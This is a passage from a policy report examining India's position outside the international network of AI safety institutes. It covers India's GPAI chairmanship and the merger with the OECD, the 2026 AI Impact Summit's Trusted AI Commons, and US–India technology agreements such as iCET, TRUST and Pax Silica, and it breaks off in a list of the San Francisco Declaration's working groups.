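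The argument about freedom of action comes closest to official Indian policy. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister who spoke for India, called the UN the foremost platform for building global consensus and said developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance, IANS reported. He did not mention the Network, but a government with this view might hesitate to join a ten-member group, especially when its American member speaks of promoting American values.

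India has been less hesitant elsewhere. On 15 November 2026, it and six members of the Network signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains under Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, according to Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). The proposed areas of work include AI security and resilience. It would be hard to argue that exchanging test methods compromises India's independence more than signing this declaration. Singh's point about capacity also supports joining, because India could build the capacity he wants by running tests alongside experienced institutes.

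None of this shows why India is outside the network. It is not publicly known whether the government has applied, declined an invitation or never received one.

### Kenya's experience

A country can join the Network and contribute useful technical work without having a company that builds the most advanced models. Kenya has no such company but has been a member from the start. Its staff marked and analysed Kiswahili responses in both 2025 exercises. For the second, they also translated the test tasks into Kiswahili and wrote ten new ones on fraud.

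Kenya's influence is more limited than its contribution suggests. Adan and colleagues coded every member's published role, distinguishing between designing a test and controlling the models, computing power and software it runs on. They found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own methods. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so national income alone doesn't explain the division of labour. The published reports don't show whether either country wanted a larger role, and they may understate what participants did.

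If India joined on the same terms, it could end up supplying translators and annotators for tests that other countries design and run. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. India is better placed than Kenya to ask for this. By their account, the Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. The IndiaAI Mission, by contrast, has a large computing budget, but India's institute still lacks a formally constituted team to use some of it for joint tests.

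## India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI

India is outside the Network, but it helped found the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and chaired it in 2024. GPAI brings governments and independent experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. It covers more subjects than a safety institute does, including jobs, farming and the environment, and its experts mostly produce reports and databases. While India was chair, GPAI ran a project on the safety of generative AI and merged with the AI work of the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries and do not include India.

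### How GPAI worked

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019, and 14 countries and the EU launched it on 15 June 2020. The founders included India, the United States, the UK, Japan and Singapore. They wanted to connect theory and practice by supporting research and applied projects, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The OECD, which GPAI later merged with, hosted the secretariat in Paris from the start, and members had to endorse the values in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI.

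GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gave final authority to a council of member governments. Ministers met once a year and officials three times. The experts took part as individuals, not as country representatives, although each government could nominate up to three. They worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

Support centres organised the groups' meetings and helped run their projects. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, served the first two groups, and a centre at Inria, the French computing research institute, served the other two, according to CEIMIA's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2025). In December 2023 members appointed a third centre at NICT, Japan's communications research institute in Tokyo. Each host country paid for its own centre. India had no centre, so much of the staff support for GPAI's projects came from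 Canada, France and Japan even while India was chair.

Experts proposed projects to a steering committee split equally between governments and experts. The committee assembled a yearly work plan, which officials on the council approved. The experts alone were responsible for the content of their final reports. GPAI did not work on national defence or write high-level rules for AI.

The lead chair was a country serving for one year. It chaired the council, hosted the annual summit, spoke publicly for the members and could call extra meetings. It proposed the themes for its year while it was still the incoming chair. Ministers had to approve those themes, and if any member objected to a proposal, it usually needed a two-thirds majority. India could steer the agenda but could not order a project or commit other members' money.

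### India's election and the 2023 summit

India won the chair in 2022 with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. Canada and the United States came next and took two additional government seats on the steering committee, according to Business Today's *India to assume the chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). India was incoming chair in 2023 and lead chair in 2024, and expected to be outgoing chair in 2025, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Some Indian reports, including Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022), put the start of India's term a year too early. Japan became lead chair in November 2022, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022) confirms.

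India hosted the December 2023 summit in New Delhi at the end of Japan's term as chair. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's minister of state for IT, said the 29 members unanimously adopted a declaration after a four-and-a-half-hour ministerial meeting.

GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) describes India's aims for its year as chair. India wanted projects that would give researchers fairer access to computing power, diverse datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. Ministers backed "the intention of India" to promote such projects, but no member promised an amount of computing power or named a dataset it would share. The ministers were firmer about agriculture, adopting it as a new theme for GPAI. They also agreed to seek a more diverse membership, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries,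 and to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

In *Advancing the India-U.S. Partnership on AI* (2024), Mohanty and Singh suggested that India and the United States, as founding members of GPAI, could help it build scientific consensus on AI risks. They also saw a need for global benchmarks to test the safety of language models before release.

### The safety projects

GPAI's main safety project in 2024 was SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI). Members approved it in New Delhi as part of the 2024 work plan, but the idea did not come mainly from India. The G7 countries had decided in October 2023 to work with GPAI on practical projects, and two GPAI experts, Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, had pushed for SAFE, according to NICT's *SAFE Project*. The project had three steps: find existing safety work, assess how well it works, and present solutions to member countries.

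The Tokyo centre ran SAFE on a short timetable. It invited about 400 experts to apply and selected 18, who held their first full meeting in October 2024. The project ended that December, although its reports came out later. It had two main products:

- **A review of testing methods.** Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, surveyed how safety institutes, researchers and developers check models. The methods include studying a model's internal workings, auditing its training data and attacking it to find weaknesses. They also found that engineers and regulators use words such as "safety" and "explainability" differently, which makes it harder for countries to align their policies.
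- **A database of risks and safeguards.** Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, describe a searchable catalogue that links each risk to known safeguards and the organisations working on them. It also marks risks for which good safeguards are missing.

Both products belong mostly to the first of SAFE's three steps. They can help a new safety institute find a method, but the institute would still have to find out whether it works on the models it cares about. Neither is the kind of benchmark Mohanty and Singh wanted.

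A government school in Dubai led work on the database, with the French safety centre CeSIA as the lead research agency. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, helped fund it, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance contributed, although China is not a GPAI member. The Dubai school has since expanded the database under the name GRASP, according to *AI safety solutions mapping*. No Indian institution is named as a partner in the project.

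India featured more directly in a smaller project on harmful content. Social media companies use AI systems called classifiers to flag posts for removal, and usually train them on private data. GPAI experts studied political hate speech during two Indian elections and proposed training classifiers on semi-public datasets instead. *Working Group on Responsible AI*, GPAI's archive of that group's work, lists a report from 2023 and a November 2024 update on the Indian pilot. Two other projects in the archive dealt with transparency and with putting responsible AI into wider use.

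| Project | Who ran it | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE: testing methods | Tokyo centre and GPAI experts | A review, published in September 2025 |
| SAFE: risks and safeguards | Tokyo centre, with partners in Dubai and France | A searchable database and a report |
| Harmful-content classifiers | Responsible AI group | Two reports on political hate speech in India |
| Algorithmic transparency in the public sector | Responsible AI and data governance groups | A review, case studies from Chile, the EU and the UK, and recommendations |
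| Scaling responsible AI solutions | Responsible AI group | A report on building a network for sharing knowledge |

Experts did all of this work. The SAFE reports and the archive carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve the reports, which should not be taken as their positions. Governments had approved the work plan, and so agreed that the experts should study these subjects, but they did not adopt the findings. The nearest they came to a commitment was a promise in the 2023 declaration to adopt "relevant projects" where these suited each country's priorities. On the five-step scale, SAFE is at level 3, while the ministers' commitments remained at level 1.

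### The merger with the OECD's AI work

GPAI's most urgent problem in 2024 was the future of its secretariat. The hosting agreement with the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and members had failed to negotiate a new one. They extended it to 30 June 2024 and formed a working group, at first with 18 members, to find a lasting arrangement. According to GPAI's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the group proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD and keeping the existing structure, or creating a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. Officials on the council chose the joint body in March and approved its final terms on 26 June.

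Ministers announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3–4 July. Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for IT, chaired the ministerial council, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). In GPAI's *New Delhi Declaration* (2024), the ministers promised that all members would participate equally, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. The new body started with 44 countries, according to the OECD's *GPAI and OECD unite to advance coordinated international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024).

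| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, not counting the EU | 28 | 44 |
| Of these, countries outside the OECD | 6 | 6 |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
| Yearly fee for a country outside the OECD | €54,000 | €20,000 |
| Reports under the GPAI name | Experts responsible for content | Member governments approve |

Experts can still publish without the members' approval, but under a related label. *Rethinking AI data* describes a 2026 example, a "GPAI-associated" report on data sharing.

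The merger arguably secured GPAI's future. Members had already failed once to agree on hosting, and an independent secretariat would have needed a new home and continued funding. The joint body relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, which allowed it to cut the fee for countries such as India by more than half. The merger also ended duplication between two sets of meetings and two networks of experts. The Indian government presented the outcome as evidence of India's leadership in global AI discussions.

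The merger also gave the OECD a much larger role. Less than seven months after ministers in New Delhi had pledged to strengthen GPAI's independence, they placed it under the OECD's rules of procedure. GPAI's members approve its budget, but that budget becomes part of the overall OECD budget. NICT describes SAFE after the merger as a project "directly under the OECD", whereas earlier GPAI publications carried a standard notice that GPAI and the OECD were separate entities.

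The change in membership also worked against India's aims. All 16 countries that joined through the merger were OECD members, 13 of them European and three Latin American. The six countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) therefore fell from about a fifth of GPAI's countries to about a seventh.

Equal membership has had practical effects, however. Serbia became a co-chair for 2025, and Singapore co-chaired the 2026 council. The consensus rule also gives India a veto it previously lacked over new members and work priorities, although any OECD country could use the same veto to block a shift towards developing countries. During negotiations over the terms, one member asked for clearer wording on equal footing and budget oversight. Countries outside the OECD had the most to gain from this, but the published account does not name the member, so the request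 can't be attributed to India.

The merger probably kept GPAI going, but it lost much of the independence that ministers had endorsed in 2023. The loss to technical safety work was modest because GPAI's experts had depended on the support centres before the merger, and the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo all survived it.

India shared the chair with Slovakia for the rest of 2024, then handed it over at the Belgrade summit on 3–4 December, where Serbia and Slovakia presided. In GPAI's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (2024), ministers credited India with bringing governments and experts together, including through online meetings. They also confirmed that the merged body would be called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The merger terms did not include the post of outgoing chair, which India had expected to hold in 2025.

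### The 2026 council in New Delhi

GPAI's council met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. MeitY hosted the meeting, but Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea chaired it. The council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU. Malta and Saudi Arabia are high-income countries, so their admission did little for India's goal of bringing in poorer ones.

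GPAI's summary of the council meeting (2026) lists the main projects that ministers and heads of delegation discussed:

- tracking public policy, investment and computing capacity;
- making it easier for organisations to report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI;
- analysing new developments, including AI agents;
- adding open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI, partly as a contribution to the summit's Trusted AI Commons;
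- writing a policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside GPAI;
- studying the effects of AI on agriculture and other priority sectors.

The catalogue comes closest to technical safety cooperation, since testers in any country could use the tools. None of the listed projects is a joint test of models. The list still includes agriculture, which was part of India's 2023 programme, and the toolkit could help countries that have not joined. India had also asked for fairer access to computing for researchers. GPAI now plans to publish live data on computing capacity, which could help governments see where it is scarce, but the list includes no arrangement for sharing that capacity.

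## The 2026 AI Impact Summit as a channel for technical work

As host of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India could set an agenda for technical cooperation without first joining anyone else's institution. The Network and GPAI's council both planned meetings in New Delhi that week, and India signed new agreements with the United States. A group of governments that had been preparing since 2025 produced most of the summit's own technical work.

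### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

India organised the summit around seven working groups and chaired each one alongside other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Balaraman Ravindran, India's adviser on the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on Safe and Trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Only governments and international organisations could be members. Ravindran recalled in the Singh and Ravindran podcast that the three chairs discussed wording and mechanisms but never disagreed about the substance. All three wanted to avoid rules that would hold back the use of AI.

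The programme for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), a meeting at IIT Madras on 11 December 2025, gives the group's two tasks as exploring an open repository of safety resources, focused on developing countries, and finding practical ways for those countries to apply principles of AI governance. Companies were outside the group, but the programme lists speakers from Microsoft, Infosys and Anthropic, and a keynote by the president of MLCommons, an industry-funded organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. It also lists Patrick Keane of the UK AI Security Institute on a panel about the repository. The panels were still provisional, so his listing shows that the organisers wanted the British institute involved, but not that he attended.

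The group produced a document for each task. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists them as the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons and the Guidance Note on AI Governance. Ravindran described the guidance note as a list of issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation, training and computing power. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, and he thought almost none would have if it had been prescriptive. The note may help an official draft a policy but would be of little use to an evaluator. The group's contribution to technical cooperation therefore depends on the Commons.

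### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to give people who test AI systems a shared place to find tools and methods. The Press Information Bureau (2025) called the idea an "AI Safety Commons" in December, and the new name appeared in the draft summit declaration by 10 February.

Its planned contents include evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for auditing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, describes an open, federated repository that can connect collections held by different organisations. Contributors would take part voluntarily. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the plan, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria,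 Singapore and the UK, but not the United States.

CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania using a shared benchmark to check an AI system for fairness before buying it. This could save months of work if the benchmark suits the country. The Network's trouble with Telugu suggests that a useful entry in the Commons would need to record which languages a test covers and who checked it.

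On 17 February, during the summit, the organisers, the OECD, the UK AI Security Institute and several technology organisations invited developers to submit open-source testing tools by the end of March for the OECD's catalogue and the Commons. This is the clearest link between the summit and a foreign safety institute's technical work, although inviting tools requires much less of both sides than running a joint test.

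The Commons had not launched by June 2026. Ravindran said that his team had started gathering resources and would announce it soon, but that governments had not committed enough money for it to develop anything itself. It would begin by making other people's work easier to find. He hoped that evidence that people were using it would later attract research money to fill the gaps. It is unclear whether the Commons had opened or had any users by late 2026.

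Its sister project, the Global AI Impact Commons, which collects examples of AI in use, was further along and already had several case studies by June. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) warn that even this project needs stable funding and continuous editing to stay reliable. Testing tools arguably need more maintenance than case studies, because a benchmark loses its value once models have learned its answers or become too capable for it.

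India has promoted similar repositories before. During its G20 presidency, it launched one for digital public infrastructure, such as payment and identity systems, and it has proposed a cybersecurity portal at the UN. Basu (2026) argues in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* that these projects let India lead developing countries without taking sides between the major powers. That helps explain why India won such wide support for the Commons. But Basu also points out that listing good practices does not replace cooperating on the work needed to develop them.

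Some of that work may come from a research network on trustworthy AI in the Global South, also launched at the summit and run by research institutes and civil society organisations. Its planned projects include multilingual benchmarks and evaluation methods, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Ravindran, who is involved, said the network has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing but no government backing, so it is not itself cooperation between states. It could still supply the Commons with tests designed for the places where people will use AI systems.

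### What governments signed

In the short "Secure and Trusted AI" section of the summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments agree that secure, trustworthy and robust AI is "foundational to building trust" and to gaining AI's benefits. They recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also "recognize the development" of the Trusted AI Commons, which they call voluntary and non-binding. No government promises to contribute a tool, pay for the secretariat or test a model.

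Negotiators had settled this section of the declaration before the summit opened, and nothing ministers or researchers said about safety in New Delhi changed it. The draft of 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has the same wording as the final text.

The ministry lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Press reports give lower totals partly because some countries joined after the declaration came out on 21 February. The United States, the UK, China and Russia all endorsed it, as did every member of the Network. India therefore won formal support from every government it might want to test models with, but only for shared principles.

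The American and British endorsements were a diplomatic success, since both countries had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, still told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. But the United States did not join the Commons endorsement, which suggests that it can be unwilling to support even a voluntary technical project.

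Brazil had the opposite complaint, because it wanted the UN to have a central role and the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. President Lula was reportedly reluctant to endorse it (Dias, 2026, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*). The easy agreement Ravindran described inside the working group did not extend to the summit's wider politics.

### What companies promised

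Thirteen AI developers signed the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Indian companies Sarvam AI and Gnani AI. The companies made two voluntary promises:

- to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to improve testing across languages, cultures and local uses, especially for groups that existing evaluations cover poorly.

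Under the first promise, companies are to publish usage information by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the India summit's outcomes by the consultancy The Asia Group. They are expected to report progress through channels such as the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. As of December 2026 the deadline has not passed, so a lack of published results would not yet mean that a company had broken its promise.

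Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. This fits the second promise, but it is a company project. Neither promise gives the Indian government access to a model or a say in how a company tests it. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight", and that two companies, which he did not name, still declined to sign.

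The summit's outcomes involve very different kinds of cooperation:

| Outcome | Who backed it | Level on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 1: shared principles |
| Guidance note on governance | 22 countries | 1, since it concerns policy and not testing |
| Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF | 3, once countries contribute tools and others can use them |
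| Company commitments | 13 companies | None: companies made the promises |
| Global South research network | Research institutes and civil society groups | None: governments are not members |

### Did the summit neglect safety?

Critics argue that India turned a series of meetings about AI's dangers into a promotion of its benefits. During the summit, Sinha (2026) wrote in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that it completed a shift away from safety and regulation that had begun in Paris. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said afterwards, in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), that child safety, national security and loss of control had been urgent topics in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome.

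The declaration largely supports them. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi text also doesn't contain the words "risk" or "frontier". Counting words is a crude test, because governments can do the same work under another name, as the American institute does under the heading of standards. But the New Delhi text also does not mention cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control or testing powerful models before release. The closest it comes is a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

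Brakel's complaint needs qualifying because child safety did reach the summit's official results, though not the declaration. IndiaAI lists a document called *AI and Child Safety* among the key outcomes. None of the other titles on the list refers to national security or loss of control.

Ravindran rejects the charge of neglect. He estimated that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That estimate doesn't settle the argument, because it would include a session on cheaper computing. He argues more convincingly from the needs of countries that rely on AI for basic services. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice in a local language endangers its users, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon. By this standard, the Commons and the promise on multilingual testing are safety work,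 and earlier summits paid too little attention to the people this work is meant to protect.

Brookings contributors take a position between the two. They agree that the focus had moved to spreading the use of AI, but found that safety still came up in sessions on testing and standards, where participants discussed how quickly new models outgrow existing benchmarks. Yoshua Bengio also presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. The summit thus included discussion of dangerous capabilities, but governments made no commitment on them.

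The documents support Ravindran's claim that the summit widened safety work, but they don't show that work on extreme risks expanded as much. Red-teaming tools in the Commons could in principle help evaluators look for dangerous capabilities. However, an open repository is a poor place for the most sensitive tests, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may also help someone make one. Governments would need a more restricted way to share such tests, and the summit did not create one.

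This omission soon became more serious. By June, Ravindran was calling it alarming and unexpected that models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. He said India would have to use foreign models to find weaknesses in its own software, because it was not clear that Indian models could do so. He wants governments at the Geneva summit to commit more resources to carrying out what they agree. Tejas Bharadwaj, in his essay for Singh and colleagues, suggests that the Swiss hosts start talks on an international institution for auditing AI models. The institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would also give developing countries access to evaluation tools.

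## The United States: from common AI standards to supply chains

The United States is the obvious partner for an Indian institute that wants to test leading models, because American companies build most of them and some already give the US government access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside the standards body NIST, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In January 2023, the US and Indian governments promised to work towards common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, but their 2026 agreements deal mostly with chips, minerals, data centres and investment.

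### What iCET delivered

The promise on standards was part of the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which the national security advisers Ajit Doval and Jake Sullivan launched in Washington. Their staffs ran it, with support from the Indian foreign ministry and the US State Department. Besides AI, it covered semiconductors, defence, space, telecoms, biotechnology and quantum computing.

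A common benchmark would have let Indian and American evaluators compare their results directly. Building one would have counted as level 3 on the five-step scale, since a shared benchmark is a joint tool.

It is hard to tell how seriously the governments meant their promise on AI standards. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024), an assessment for Carnegie India, judges the initiative by official statements and fact sheets and discusses the weaknesses of this method. Officials have political reasons to "pad" such texts, although the assessment found nothing false in them. But a negotiator told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that the phrases in a fact sheet were "hard-won words", and whatever appears there becomes a point of policy. The promise therefore gave officials permission to start work, but did not show that anyone had started.

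Chaudhuri and Bhandari's overall verdict in October 2024 was that iCET was delivering. Their best evidence came from other fields:

- The American chipmaker Micron began building a $2.75 billion assembly and testing plant in Gujarat, after the Indian authorities settled its tax treatment in under six months.
- A new Strategic Trade Dialogue helped Indian companies with American export controls. Some obtained licences in three or four months instead of a year or more.
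- India joined the Artemis Accords on space exploration, which a senior official said it would not have done without iCET.

The reviews did cover AI. Sullivan and Doval held the second one in New Delhi in June 2024, and their fact sheet included new collaboration in AI and quantum technologies, along with fellowships and money for exchanges. India, the United States and South Korea had held their first technology dialogue in Seoul that March. During Prime Minister Modi's state visit in June 2023, he and President Biden had announced a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies. Such grants can support good research, but they fund separate projects and do not commit either government to a shared way of testing models.

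In April 2025, *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?* (Chaudhuri, 2025) assessed the AI work much less favourably, describing iCET as "less successful" in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology than in chips, defence and space. Officials on both sides recognised that an AI dialogue had been largely absent under President Biden. Chaudhuri ran Carnegie India, which had hosted many of the meetings around iCET, and he was generally enthusiastic about the initiative, which makes his criticism more credible.

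No common benchmark from iCET is publicly known, nor is any joint work on AI testing between NIST and an Indian body. Standards experts may have exchanged drafts without announcing it, but a finished benchmark would be harder to miss because evaluators in both countries would need to use it.

Chaudhuri and Bhandari's account of the successes suggests why AI standards lagged. The US Commerce Department and the Indian foreign ministry were clearly responsible for the Strategic Trade Dialogue, and Indian companies badly wanted what it offered. About 50 of them, along with officials and researchers, came to a workshop on export controls in Bengaluru in April 2023. Micron needed somewhere to expand after Chinese regulators criticised its products. No comparable group of companies was pressing for results on AI standards, and India did not announce a safety institute until January 2025.

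The interest in hardware also predated the later agreements. When officials, companies and think tanks met in December 2022 to help set iCET's agenda, they discussed AI "with a focus on compute", meaning the processors and data centres that AI runs on. One of India's main reasons for wanting iCET was easier access to American technology. The change after 2023 was therefore partly a return to what Indian officials and industry had asked for at the start.

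### TRUST and its AI roadmap

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi replaced iCET with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) on 13 February 2025. Its central AI promise was a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure", due by the end of that year. The roadmap was meant to help companies invest in data centres and to give India access to computing power and AI processors, with controls to protect the technology. Even if officials had finished it on time, nothing in that description would have required them to cover model testing.

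The emphasis on processors came from a rule the Biden administration issued just before leaving office, which sorted countries into tiers for the export of AI computing power. The rule put India in the second tier and limited how much it could import unless the equipment sat in a trusted and secure facility. Chaudhuri compared this to being promised business class and then given a seat at the back of the plane. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which removed one obstacle but did not produce a roadmap.

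Work on the roadmap had started by April 2025, and officials wanted it ready for Trump's expected visit to India in the last quarter of that year. No published version has come to light. The roadmap still seems to have been unfinished in February 2026, when the two governments invoked TRUST in a joint statement, discussed below, but didn't mention a roadmap. They also repeated its aims, including access to "compute and processors for AI", as things they still intended to do. Officials may have written one and kept it confidential, but a company or a safety institute could not have used it to plan joint work.

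Relations between the two countries deteriorated in the meantime. The United States imposed a 25 per cent "reciprocal" tariff on Indian goods, and then another 25 per cent because India was buying Russian oil. Chaudhuri had reported earlier that insiders expected trade, along with reform of India's nuclear liability law, to "ultimately shade all else" in the partnership. Technology officials could still meet, but they had less reason to expect their leaders to sign anything.

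The tariffs may not explain the whole delay. A US national security adviser had already cancelled a trip planned for April 2025. It was also unclear whether the national security advisers would lead TRUST, as they had led iCET, or leave it to their deputies. Chaudhuri thought delegating it would be a mistake, because the advisers' involvement showed the rest of the bureaucracy that the work mattered.

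The dispute eased in February 2026. On the 7th, the two governments announced a framework for an interim trade agreement (India's Ministry of Commerce & Industry, *United States-India Joint Statement*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump cut the reciprocal tariff to 18 per cent and removed the levy over Russian oil after Modi agreed to stop buying it. Two weeks later, India joined the American supply-chain grouping that had started without it.

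### Joining Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the materials, factories and infrastructure behind AI. India was not in the initial group, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted. India was invited in January and signed the declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. The Wire reported that India also signed a "bilateral addendum".

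The Pax Silica Declaration starts from supply chains. In the version on a Lithuanian government website, the signatories call a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security and expect AI to drive demand for energy and critical minerals, among other things. They also recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", which is close to iCET's language. But iCET paired trustworthiness with standards and benchmarks, which an evaluator could have used to judge whether a system was trustworthy.

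Indian and American officials described the signing in similar terms. The Indian foreign ministry welcomed a shared commitment to resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and AI innovation (News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, spoke at the ceremony about "economic coercion and blackmail" against America's friends (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). Neither article mentions testing AI models.

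### Against the "paralysis of fear"

The two governments went further in a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which they issued alongside the declaration. They express a wish to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" towards "the dynamism of AI opportunity", according to the text reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026).

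The governments argue from international competition, writing that a significant risk for the free world is "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead ...". If that is right, caution carries its own risk, because rules that slow down American and Indian developers could let less friendly countries set the pace. This is a serious argument, and people can accept it without believing that AI is harmless. But it assumes that falling behind is the more urgent danger, and the governments offer no evidence for this in the statement.

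NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order* reported that the two governments had called failure to lead the "greatest" risk. They actually called it "a significant risk", which is weaker and allows for others, though they do not name any.

The firmest language in the statement is about the kind of regulation each country should have at home. The two sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that promote innovation and investment, whereas on computing and chips they "plan", "seek" and "intend" to cooperate. They also want builders and startups to be able to "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". This treats testing as a step companies take before going to market, and the governments give themselves no role in it.

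India could still require safety tests under a pledge of this sort. An Indian minister could argue that a testing rule is good for innovation because people adopt AI faster when they trust it. The pledge evidently did not end the domestic debate, since officials were still planning a legal framework for AI companies in April. India also may not adopt American arrangements even though it agrees with Washington on the general direction. After the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, experts quoted in the Deccan Chronicle wanted India to write its own rules instead of copying the accord.

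The State Department hosted a second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, where 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, closely follows the February US–India statement but leaves out its references to the "paralysis of fear" and the failure to lead.

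| Subject | US–India statement, February 2026 | Multi-country statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A pledge to adopt rules that promote innovation | Support for such rules, without the pledge |
| Chips, energy and minerals | Possible joint research and development under Pax Silica | Joint research and development, and possible joint exports of AI technology |
| Computing | Cooperation on developing and obtaining computing power and processors | Wider access to computing power |
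| AI models | Advancing innovation in models and applications | The same, specifying "trusted" models, both open and closed |
| Risk from AI | Failure to lead | Not mentioned |
| Government testing of models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The June signatories also want "workers, citizens, communities" to be able to test and deploy AI, whereas the February text named coders, creators and startups. These changes make the later statement milder but do not restore safety testing. Helberg's own summary was as combative as before. He said the future of AI would depend on "who builds first" and not on who regulates first (South Asian Herald (2026)).

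### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica gained a possible venue for technical work on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Six are members of the international network of safety institutes: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

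The signatories proposed five working groups. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists their subjects as follows:

- policies that favour innovation;
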